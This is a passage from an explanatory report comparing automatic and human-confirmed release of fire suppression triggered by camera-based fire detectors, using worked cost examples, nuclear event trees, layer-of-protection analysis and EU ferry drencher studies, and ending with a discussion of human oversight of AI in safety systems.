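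Another study in Müller's review, from 2025, found that a detector's errors could reduce people's performance without reducing their trust in it. Asking people whether they trust the system may therefore not reveal the problem, so unannounced drills should include false alarms and pictures of fires that the detector has not marked.

A missed fire may be a detector's most dangerous error, because no alarm prompts anyone to check. Dumitru and Spînu point out that one operator in a monitoring centre may watch dozens of video streams, and attention drops significantly after a fairly short time. Companies install automatic detection partly for this reason, so it makes little sense to rely on the same operator to notice fires the detector misses.

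### When a person sees the same picture

A guard who checks an alarm on a screen usually sees the same picture that the detector analyzed. The guard can still reject many false alarms, because people can tell that a lamp belongs on the wall, that the man in the orange jacket is the electrician, or that the flames are on a poster.

A picture helps less when it doesn't show enough to tell whether an alarm is real. Sandireddy examined the highest-scoring pictures among those labelled harmless and found fog in a forest, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp. Some of the false alarms came from fixed cameras on hillsides, where the detector had marked a small spot near the horizon. Sandireddy could not tell whether some of these spots were real smoke that the labellers had missed, and a guard with two minutes to check the same picture would do no better.

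The detector may also have learned its errors from the people who labelled its training images, since some of their labels are doubtful. In one D-Fire picture, somebody labelled a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers as smoke. A detector trained on many such labels would raise alarms for steam, and a guard who makes the same mistake as the labellers would approve those alarms.

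The size of this overlap determines how much a second look helps. Suppose a guard at the invented site looks at the camera's own picture and approves 95% of real alarms. If the guard also approves 1% of false alarms, about one approved alarm in 21 is real. Suppose instead that the guard approves half of the false alarms, because most are caused by steam that also looks like smoke to the guard. Then only about one approved alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the guard is just as skilled at judging ordinary pictures.

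More time can help even with the same camera, because a fire usually grows and its smoke spreads, while a lamp stays the same. Recorded video from before the alarm can show whether the bright patch appeared gradually or when a technician switched on a light. These checks take seconds that the owner has to include in the required time, and they work poorly for a smouldering power supply that changes little in five minutes.

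### What separate evidence adds

A thermal camera can resolve cases that an ordinary image leaves uncertain, because it records the long-wave infrared radiation that warm objects give off. A poster of flames is at about the same temperature as the wall behind it, so it would not stand out in a thermal image. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, this radiation also passes through smoke, so a thermal camera can detect a flame that smoke hides from an ordinary camera.

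| What is in front of the camera | Ordinary picture | Thermal picture |
|---|---|---|
| Poster of flames | Looks like fire | Close to room temperature |
| Fog or dust | Looks like smoke | No hot source |
| Flame behind thick smoke | Flame hidden | Bright region |
| Charcoal grill in use | Glowing charcoal or smoke | Hot source |

The last row is the Wanlong problem, in which a thermal view can show that something is hot, but a person has to know the room to tell whether it should be. The data hall has the same problem on a larger scale because it is full of computers, which Al Rashdan and colleagues list among the objects that can mislead an infrared camera. A guard would need to know how warm a healthy power supply normally looks, or be able to compare tonight's thermal image with last week's.

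*Video system for cargo fire verification*, by Willms, Kruell and Shirer, describes a system that shows an aircraft's crew pictures of the cargo bay, which they cannot enter in flight. Its near-infrared lamps let the crew see in the dark, but the cameras record reflected light, much as ordinary cameras do, and don't measure heat. If a conventional smoke detector raises the alarm, the video gives the crew separate evidence. But the system also detects fires from its own video, and the crew then check those alarms using the same cameras that produced them.

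When there is smoke but no flame, a thermal camera may add little until something gets hot enough to stand out. Al Rashdan and colleagues mention a night-time system that shines a laser across the area and detects the light scattering as smoke builds up. A conventional smoke detector close to the rack would also give separate evidence and cost much less.

Each independent check can greatly increase the share of approved alarms that are real. Suppose that at the invented site, a guard looking at the ordinary picture and a check of a thermal view each confirm 95% of real fires and 1% of false alarms, and that their errors are independent. About 82% of the alarms that pass both checks are then real, compared with one in 21 for the guard alone. However, the thermal check also rejects some real fires. Of every 100 fires, the cameras detect 95, the guard approves about 90, and about 86 pass both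 checks.

Those gains depend on the guard judging independently of the thermal result, just as the gains from requiring two detectors to agree depend on the detectors being independent. They would be much smaller if the guard saw the thermal result first and approved whatever it had confirmed. A guard who records a judgement on the ordinary picture before seeing the thermal one is more likely to judge independently, although this takes a few extra seconds.

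## How a facility compares the designs

An owner can compare the designs by weighing the added fire losses from human delays and errors against the unnecessary discharges that human confirmation prevents.

### The break-even point

For a single alarm, let *p* be the chance that it is real and *r* the share of false alarms that a person rejects. Let *H* be the harm of an unneeded discharge and *D* the average extra fire loss from human delay and error when the alarm is real.

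Under automatic release, every false alarm causes a discharge, so the expected harm per alarm is (1 − p)H. With confirmation, unneeded discharges cost only (1 − p)(1 − r)H, but real fires add pD. Automatic release is cheaper when

(1 − p)H < (1 − p)(1 − r)H + pD

which simplifies to

pD > (1 − p)rH

The left side is the loss that waiting for a person adds in real fires, and the right side is the loss the person prevents by rejecting false alarms. If *D* is ten times *H* and the person rejects 90% of false alarms, automatic release results in less total loss when there is more than one real alarm for every 11 false ones.

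The inequality leaves out fires that the detector misses, because neither design releases suppressant for them. It also leaves out the guard's wages, which is reasonable if the guard already works there. But covering a desk day and night takes at least four full-time people, and hiring them only to confirm alarms could cost more than the losses they prevent.

### An invented facility

The following facility is the invented 50-camera site from the base-rate example, which has one fire every ten years on average. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

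| Input | One detector | Two detectors that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fires detected | 95% | 90% |
| False alarms a year | 182.5 | 1 |

The guard rejects 90% of false alarms and fails to confirm 10% of real ones. A real fire that the guard doesn't confirm burns without suppression, which is a loss of 20. When the guard does confirm a real alarm, the delay causes a loss of 0.5. *D* is therefore 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.45. An unneeded discharge causes a loss of 0.1.

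Only costs that differ between the designs affect the comparison. All four designs miss the 5% of fires that a single detector would miss, so the table leaves those out. A design that requires two detectors to agree misses another 5% of fires, which adds 0.1 a year to its cost (0.1 fires × 5% × 20).

| Design | Unneeded discharges | Human delay and error | Extra missed fires | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
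| One detector, automatic | 18.25 | 0 | 0 | 18.25 |
| One detector, confirmed | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0 | 2.06 |
| Two detectors, automatic | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two detectors, confirmed | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Human confirmation is clearly better with one detector, but automatic release is slightly better with two, because the second detector leaves few false alarms for the guard to reject. Adding the second detector saves far more than adding the guard.

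With no suppression system at all, every fire would cost 20, which comes to 1.9 a year on the same basis. Both single-detector designs, including the one with a guard, cost more than that, so the owner would do better to disconnect the gas than to run it from a detector with this many false alarms.

#### When a discharge does more harm

Suppose an unneeded discharge costs $10 million instead of $100,000, perhaps because it ruins equipment that takes months to replace. With two detectors, automatic release then costs $10.1 million a year, much more than having no system, while confirmation costs $1.32 million and becomes the less expensive design. The two designs cost the same when an unneeded discharge costs about $245,000.

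A veto falls between automatic release and human confirmation. Suppose the guard stops 45% of false alarms during the countdown and holds back the gas in 2% of real fires, and the countdown adds 0.1 to the loss in each of the other real fires. With two detectors, the veto design costs 0.20 a year when discharges are cheap, the same as automatic release, and about 5.6 when they are expensive.

#### When the guard is better or worse

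In the next table, only the guard's failure rate on a real alarm varies. The third row uses the 32% rate from the earlier timing example, in which most failures were late responses.

| Guard fails on | *D* | Yearly cost, discharge costs 0.1 | Yearly cost, discharge costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of real alarms | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 2.45 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| 32% | 6.74 | 0.72 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 20 | 1.91 | 2.90 |
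| No guard, automatic release | – | 0.20 | 10.1 |

When discharges are cheap, confirmation is worthwhile only if the guard fails on fewer than about 2.6% of real alarms. To show a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 115 drills in a row without a failure. When discharges are expensive, confirmation would cost less than automatic release even if the guard failed in every fire.

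A guard's two error rates are also connected. Someone told to be certain before releasing the gas might reject 99% of false alarms but fail to release it for 20% of real ones. If a discharge does little harm, this caution would raise the yearly loss from the original 0.33 to 0.50. If a discharge is very harmful, it would reduce the loss from 1.32 to 0.60. The owner therefore has to decide how harmful a discharge is before writing the guard's instructions.

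#### When the guard and the detectors make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes the same 90% rejection rate for every false alarm, which is optimistic. Requiring two detectors to agree filters out the easy cases, such as a wall lamp that produces no smoke. The remaining false alarms are more likely to come from welding or steam, which a person can also mistake for a fire.

If the guard rejects only half of those, confirmation with two detectors costs 0.37 a year when discharges are cheap and 5.32 when they are expensive. In the expensive case, it still costs less than automatic release, but the saving is much smaller than before.

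The same overlap can affect real fires. If the detectors often give weak alarms for faint smoke and the guard dismisses those, the failure rate might rise to 25%, and the two costs would become 0.63 and 5.58. An owner who measured the guard on clear pictures and the detectors on a separate set would not notice this.

### Event trees in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants make a more detailed comparison with a detection-suppression event tree, a diagram that starts with a fire and branches wherever a step can succeed or fail. Analysts add up the probabilities of the branches in which the fire damages a chosen set of equipment before it is put out. The total is the non-suppression probability. They multiply it by how often such fires start, the fraction that are severe enough to matter, and the chance that the equipment damage leads to reactor core damage.

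*Review and Application of Updated Methods for Fire Detection and Suppression Analysis* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2025) works through an example in which an electrical cabinet burns beneath cable trays in a room with a halon system. The inputs include the following chances of failure.

| Step | Chance of failure | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detection | 13% | Unreliable 5%, out of service 1%, ineffective 7% |
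| Automatic release | 6% | Unreliable 5%, out of service 1% |
| Manual release of the fixed system | 16% | Equipment 6%, human error 10% |
| Firefighting within 12 minutes, growing fire | 30% | e^(−0.1 × 12) |

In this tree, a person is a backup to automatic release. If somebody notices a growing fire at once, the probability that suppression fails is 0.06 × 0.16 × 0.30, or about 0.3%, because all three forms have to fail. Removing the automatic branch, so that only a person can release the halon, raises the probability to about 4.8% (0.16 × 0.30). Keeping automatic release but removing the manual backup makes it 1.8% (0.06 × 0.30).

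On these figures, automatic release with a manual station is the best design against the fire. But multiplying 6% by 16% is correct only if automatic and manual release fail independently, and an empty halon cylinder would make both fail. If every automatic failure came from a part that manual release also needs, the manual station would add nothing and the result would be 1.8% instead of 0.3%.

#### What the time to damage changes

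Jung and colleagues also calculate the whole tree for different times to damage, using methods from successive US guides. The table gives the non-suppression probability with the halon system included.

| Method | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2005 guide | 13.8% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 0.35% |
| 2020 guide for cabinet fires | 0.38% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
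| 2020 guide with very early smoke warning, 2024 values | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.006% |

The sudden drop in the first row comes from the original method's assumption that, if the smoke detector fails, somebody discovers the fire after 15 minutes. That is too late to prevent damage at 15 minutes but early enough to prevent it at 20. The detector fails 13% of the time, and since the other failures rarely coincide, its failure rate accounts for nearly all the risk.

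The 2020 guide gives a result about 120 times lower at 15 minutes with the same halon system. It accounts for plant staff who notice a fire in passing and for trouble alarms that reach the control room before any fire alarm. It also treats 72% of cabinet fires as slow enough to interrupt, which in effect gives people four more minutes.

An unstaffed data hall at night has no passing staff and no control room monitoring for electrical faults, so its owner should not use the lower figures just because they are newer. The very early warning values need similar care because Taylor and colleagues found that overheating times vary widely.

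Inspectors use a simpler version of this analysis. Under NRC's *Guidance for Fire Non-Suppression Probability Analysis* (2025), they estimate detection and suppression times for automatic and manual methods, and then the overall probability that the fire is not suppressed.

#### The discharges that the tree leaves out

The event tree begins with a fire, so it excludes discharges that happen without one. Automatic release can therefore only look better in this analysis, no matter how many false alarms the detector gives.

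Nuclear engineers have to estimate those discharges separately. An older review by Gore and colleagues found about 0.12 inadvertent releases per reactor a year in US plants. Of these, 53% damaged plant equipment, or about one damaging release per reactor every 16 years. Water systems were the most likely to cause damage, followed by carbon dioxide systems.

That rate is a useful baseline, but it does not predict how a camera would perform, because those releases had many causes and the detectors were conventional. A camera that caused even one unneeded discharge a year would give a plant about eight times as many as the old systems did from all causes combined.

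FM Global's *Availability of SMART Sprinkler System* compares a sprinkler system that monitors and assesses a fire with traditional wet sprinklers on cost and availability, the share of time for which a system is ready to work. The comparison covers warehouse hazards such as rolled paper stacked more than 42 feet (13 metres) high. Added electronics can make a system faster but reduce its availability.

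### Layer-of-protection analysis in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants often use layer-of-protection analysis, a quicker method that uses round numbers. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong, multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent layer of protection fails, and compares the result with the company's target.

Companies' rules differ, but they commonly assume at least a 0.1 probability that an operator's response to an alarm will fail, so they count the response as reducing risk tenfold at most. They usually allow that much only if the operator has a clear alarm, a simple written action and at least about 10 minutes to carry it out. Actions out in the plant may need longer.

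A medium-growth fire that set off the alarm at 42 kW would reach about 5,100 kW ten minutes later. In a warehouse of plastic pallets, an analyst following this rule would give the guard no credit for reducing the risk.

Layers must also be independent. Under human confirmation, the detectors, the guard and the gas system count as one layer, because the failure of any one of them prevents the discharge. With the invented facility's figures and the 6% equipment failure rate from the nuclear example, that layer fails about 24% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.94). Under automatic release, it fails about 15% of the time, so neither design qualifies for the full tenfold credit.

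Suppose the company accepts one badly damaging fire in 1,000 years. The facility has a fire every ten years, so with only its gas system, a badly damaging fire would occur about every 42 years under confirmation and every 65 years under automatic release, both far short of the target. If ordinary sprinklers that fail 2% of the time back up the gas system, the figures become about 2,100 and 3,200 years, and both designs meet the target. Independent sprinklers can therefore make the choice between automatic release and confirmation much less important, although they open later, after the fire has done some damage.

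#### Treating the discharge as the accident

The same method can start from a false alarm. If the gas is dangerous, the accident is then a release while someone is in the room. Suppose the facility's detectors give one false alarm a year and the room is occupied 10% of the time.

| Protection against the release | Releases onto an occupied room |
|---|---|
| None, automatic release | 1 in 10 years |
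| 30-second veto | 1 in 10 years |
| Human confirmation | 1 in 100 years |
| Automatic release with a lockout valve | 1 in 1,000 years |

The guard who confirms alarms gets the tenfold credit, because no gas flows before confirmation and the guard can easily be given ten minutes to decide. A guard with a 30-second veto gets no credit, although in practice such a guard would stop some discharges. The last row is based on the assumption that staff forget to close the lockout valve on one visit in 100. Even with that error rate, a physical lock on the gas can protect people better than confirmation, without slowing the release when the room is empty.

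Layer-of-protection analysis works best for layers that prevent an accident completely, such as a valve that shuts before a tank overflows. It suits fire suppression less well because releasing gas or water onto a fire only limits the loss, so the analyst has to set separate targets for suppressed and unsuppressed fires.

### Drencher release on vehicle ferries

The most thorough published comparison of how people decide to release a suppression system comes from two studies of fires on ferries that vehicles drive on and off. Crews on these ferries fight fires on the enclosed vehicle decks with deluge systems called drenchers. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the studies, FIRESAFE and FIRESAFE II. Both used the international shipping regulator's method, formal safety assessment, in which analysts identify hazards, estimate the risk, propose improvements, calculate what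 each costs per death averted, and make recommendations.

*Study investigating cost effective measures for reducing the risk from fires*, by Wikman, Evegren and colleagues, covered a fleet of 490 ships. They tested six ways of preventing drencher failures, including remote control, cameras, the two combined, and better activation routines. Fire-resistant shutters reduced the risk most, while training gave the best value. Overall, they concluded that a quick response to fire is the most important precaution.

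#### How often the crew decides too late

The second study, *FIRESAFE II* (Leroux, Mindykowski and colleagues, 2018), counts a decision to release the drencher as late if the fire has grown too large for the drencher to have a chance of putting it out, even if water can still hold it back. It traces late decisions to three stages: making sense of the alarm, confirming the fire and assessing what to do.

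Crews commonly send a runner to find the fire, who may have to squeeze between lorries. Most ships' alarms do not show which detector went off, so the bridge crew may have to combine a section number, a drencher section and a valve number to work out where the fire probably is. Some companies skip the runner and treat the alarm as enough confirmation to start the suppression system.

| Where the fire is, and when the crew detects it | Chance of a late decision | 90% interval |
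|---|---|---|
| Enclosed vehicle deck, early detection | 27.8% | 17.1 to 43.2% |
| Enclosed vehicle deck, late detection | 40.7% | 28.1 to 56.2% |
| Open weather deck, early detection | 19.3% | 9.9 to 33.7% |
| Open weather deck, late detection | 30.0% | 18.7 to 45.5% |

The figures are for new ships, and those for existing ships are almost the same. Decisions come sooner on weather decks because those decks have no fixed detectors, so a person near the fire has usually raised the alarm.

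A crew that decides late more than a quarter of the time, even after early detection, fails much more often than the 10% of the time that layer-of-protection analysis allows. But the figures for late decisions are mostly estimates by experts who filled in the branches of a diagram, with a human error database for comparison, and none of them are counts of what crews did in fires.

#### What the improvements cost

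The table gives results for a new ferry designed mainly for passengers, over a 40-year life. Leroux and colleagues counted an improvement as cost-effective if it cost less than €7 million per death averted.

| Improvement | Lifetime cost | Deaths averted per ship | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better signs on the vehicle deck | €3,300 | 0.049 | €67,000 |
| Clearer alarm displays on the bridge | €20,000 | 0.103 | €194,000 |
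| Training and authority to start the drencher early | €214,000 | 0.202 | €1.1 million |
| Combined heat and smoke detectors | €17,500 | 0.009 | €2.0 million |
| Fire patrols every 30 minutes | €1.29 million | 0.059 | €21.8 million |

The training and authority measure averted the most deaths, and it cut total risk by about 12% on the two types of ferry that carry many passengers. It consists of writing early release into the fire procedures, permitting more of the crew to start the drencher, and assuring them that nobody will punish an honest mistake. The 12% figure depends on the experts' assumptions that the measure would reduce failures caused by lack of competence by 80% and those caused by absent decision-makers by 60%.

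On ships that carry mostly cargo, the same training cost €10.3 million per death averted and failed the test, because fewer people were aboard. All three measures aimed at the decision also paid for themselves on new ships once the study counted the ships and cargo they would save.

EMSA later combined the options from both studies in a single assessment. According to a summary from the Council of the EU, cameras and remote control of the drencher were cost-effective, separately and together, on the two passenger-heavy types of ferry. Both help a person confirm and act sooner while leaving the decision to them.

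#### Why the ferry studies do not settle automatic release

The two studies costed several drencher and decision options, but not automatic release. Automatic release would remove much of the delay that leads to late decisions, so it might reduce the risk by more than the 12% from training. However, someone would also have to count the false discharges.

Leroux and colleagues estimate 0.00528 fires per ship a year on these decks, or about one every 190 years. Suppose a ferry has one false alarm a month, the crew rejects 90% of them, and an unneeded drenching costs €10,000. By the break-even inequality, automatic release is then cheaper only if human delay and error add more than about €20 million to the cost of the average fire. That is possible where delay often leads to the loss of the whole ship, but requiring two different detectors to agree would make the case for automatic release much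 easier to prove.

A later European project, LASH FIRE, came closer to automatic release. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, lists activation of the extinguishing system among 20 lines of work and describes plans to assess the cost and risk of at least 15 measures. CORDIS's *Time for new fire safety regulations on ro-ro ships* includes autonomous water monitors for weather decks among the project's proposals.

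CORDIS's *How a fully autonomous system can help improve fire safety* describes one such monitor, FlameRanger, made by Unifire. It combines thermal imaging, video analysis and flame detectors, turns on the water when it detects a fire and shuts it off when the fire is out. A person can take over at any time with a joystick or a phone. In a demonstration video, it put out four fires in quick succession. This shows that it can aim and spray accurately, but a cost comparison would also need the number of false alarms in a year at sea that made it spray something not on fire, such as a warm exhaust pipe.

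An open deck is a sensible place to start, because it has no fixed detectors or drenchers and stray water does little harm there. On enclosed decks, the existing equipment may be good enough if crews use it promptly. *How is the shipping industry developing fire protection for new vehicles*, from RISE, the Swedish research institute that took part in the project, reports that sprinklers controlled fires in electric cars as well as in petrol and diesel cars, and were effective if someone activated them in time.

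Delays are longer on large vehicle carriers that rely on carbon dioxide, because the crew must first seal the vehicle decks and check that nobody is on them. Fires on the *Courage* in 2015, the *Honor* in 2017 and the *Höegh Xiamen* in 2020 did extensive damage even though the crews released the gas, and the owners scrapped two of the three ships.

### When nobody knows the detector's error rate

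All these methods need a false alarm rate, the number an owner buying a new camera is least likely to have. In the hypothetical facility, automatic release with two detectors is cheaper than human confirmation at one false alarm a year. At ten a year, automatic release costs 1.10 and confirmation costs 0.42. The two cost the same at about 2.45 false alarms a year.

A one-year trial without a false alarm is too short to show that the false-alarm rate is below the break-even point. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a rate of three a year, which is above break-even. The trial would have to run for about 15 months without a false alarm, and if the true rate were one a year, there would be only about a 30% chance of that happening.

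It is therefore risky to put in a best guess and choose whichever design comes out cheaper. It is safer to calculate the break-even rate and check whether the evidence places the detector clearly above or below it. If it doesn't, and a late release would not be disastrous, the owner can start with confirmation and keep recording alarms. If a late release would be disastrous, it is better to add a different kind of detector until the false alarm rate is low enough that automatic release is clearly the better design.

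### Deaths and property in the same sum

The harm *H* can include deaths only if the facility's owner assigns them a dollar value. Suppose the owner values preventing a death at $10 million, and an unneeded discharge costs $100,000 apart from any deaths. With two detectors, confirmation becomes cheaper than automatic release once a discharge has more than about a 1.5% chance of killing someone ($145,000 / $10 million). The owner can't estimate that chance from the EPA's accident record, because the record omits discharges that hurt nobody.

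Shipping regulators separate deaths from property losses more carefully. The FIRESAFE II threshold of €7 million updates older estimates of what society would pay to prevent a death. Analysts can calculate the cost per death averted before or after subtracting the value of saved ships and cargo. The international guidelines recommend starting with the figure before subtraction, because an analyst who favours a measure could overstate the savings to make it look good.

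Even so, the death count depends partly on judgement. Leroux and colleagues assumed that 8% of the people aboard die if a fire spreads and the evacuation fails. They counted a successful evacuation as one death, to allow for injuries and indirect deaths.

A single total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Releasing the gas protects the owner's servers, but a technician behind a rack may breathe it. Many companies therefore set a maximum risk of death and compare costs only among designs that meet it. That limit would probably rule out unconfirmed automatic release of carbon dioxide in an occupied room, whatever the equipment is worth.

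### People and machine-learning detectors as a team

Human reliability methods estimate how often the guard fails, and laboratory tests estimate how often the detector does, but combining the two is harder. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from a risk analysis conference, Bye (2026) asks whether analysts can assess the AI by itself or have to treat the person and the AI as one system, but leaves the question open and offers no numerical method.

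Bye argues that existing human reliability methods remain usable. Most modern methods start from what the person has to do, which he thinks matters more than the underlying technology. AI might therefore cause only the kinds of human failure that ordinary automation already causes. This is persuasive for tasks such as noticing an alarm or finding the right button, which are the same whether a neural network or a smoke detector raised the alarm.

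The case for human confirmation is weaker when the guard must judge whether the alarm is real, because the same steam can fool both the guard and the detector. Multiplying their error rates then underestimates the number of unneeded discharges. In the invented facility with one detector, assuming independent errors gives 18 unneeded discharges a year. If the guard rejects only half of the false alarms because the rest look like real smoke, there are 91.

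A more direct method is to test the guard and the detector together. The owner would show the guard the detector's real alarms, mixed with recorded fires that it caught and others that it missed, and count only correct releases, unneeded releases and fires without a release. This avoids any assumption about independence. It takes many trials, though, and the owner would have to repeat some after retraining the model or changing what the guard sees on screen.

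Bye also suggests deciding first whether the AI will affect the plant directly in real time or be used offline by engineers, who have time to check the results. A camera wired to a gas valve does the former. He considers real-time AI easier to accept if it has limited inputs and outputs and if the safety case relies on conventional equipment alongside it, as it would with an advisory camera. He notes that 94% accuracy may suit some purposes, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

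He concludes that AI should not operate in safety systems without human oversight, but he asks whether people can oversee something they do not understand, and whether those who only monitor will keep the skill to intervene. He suggests giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them active, which he calls a wild idea. On a live fire system, that would add false alarms to a job that already has too many. Yearly drills could exercise the same skill more safely, and would show whether a guard who did well in the first year still does in the fifth.
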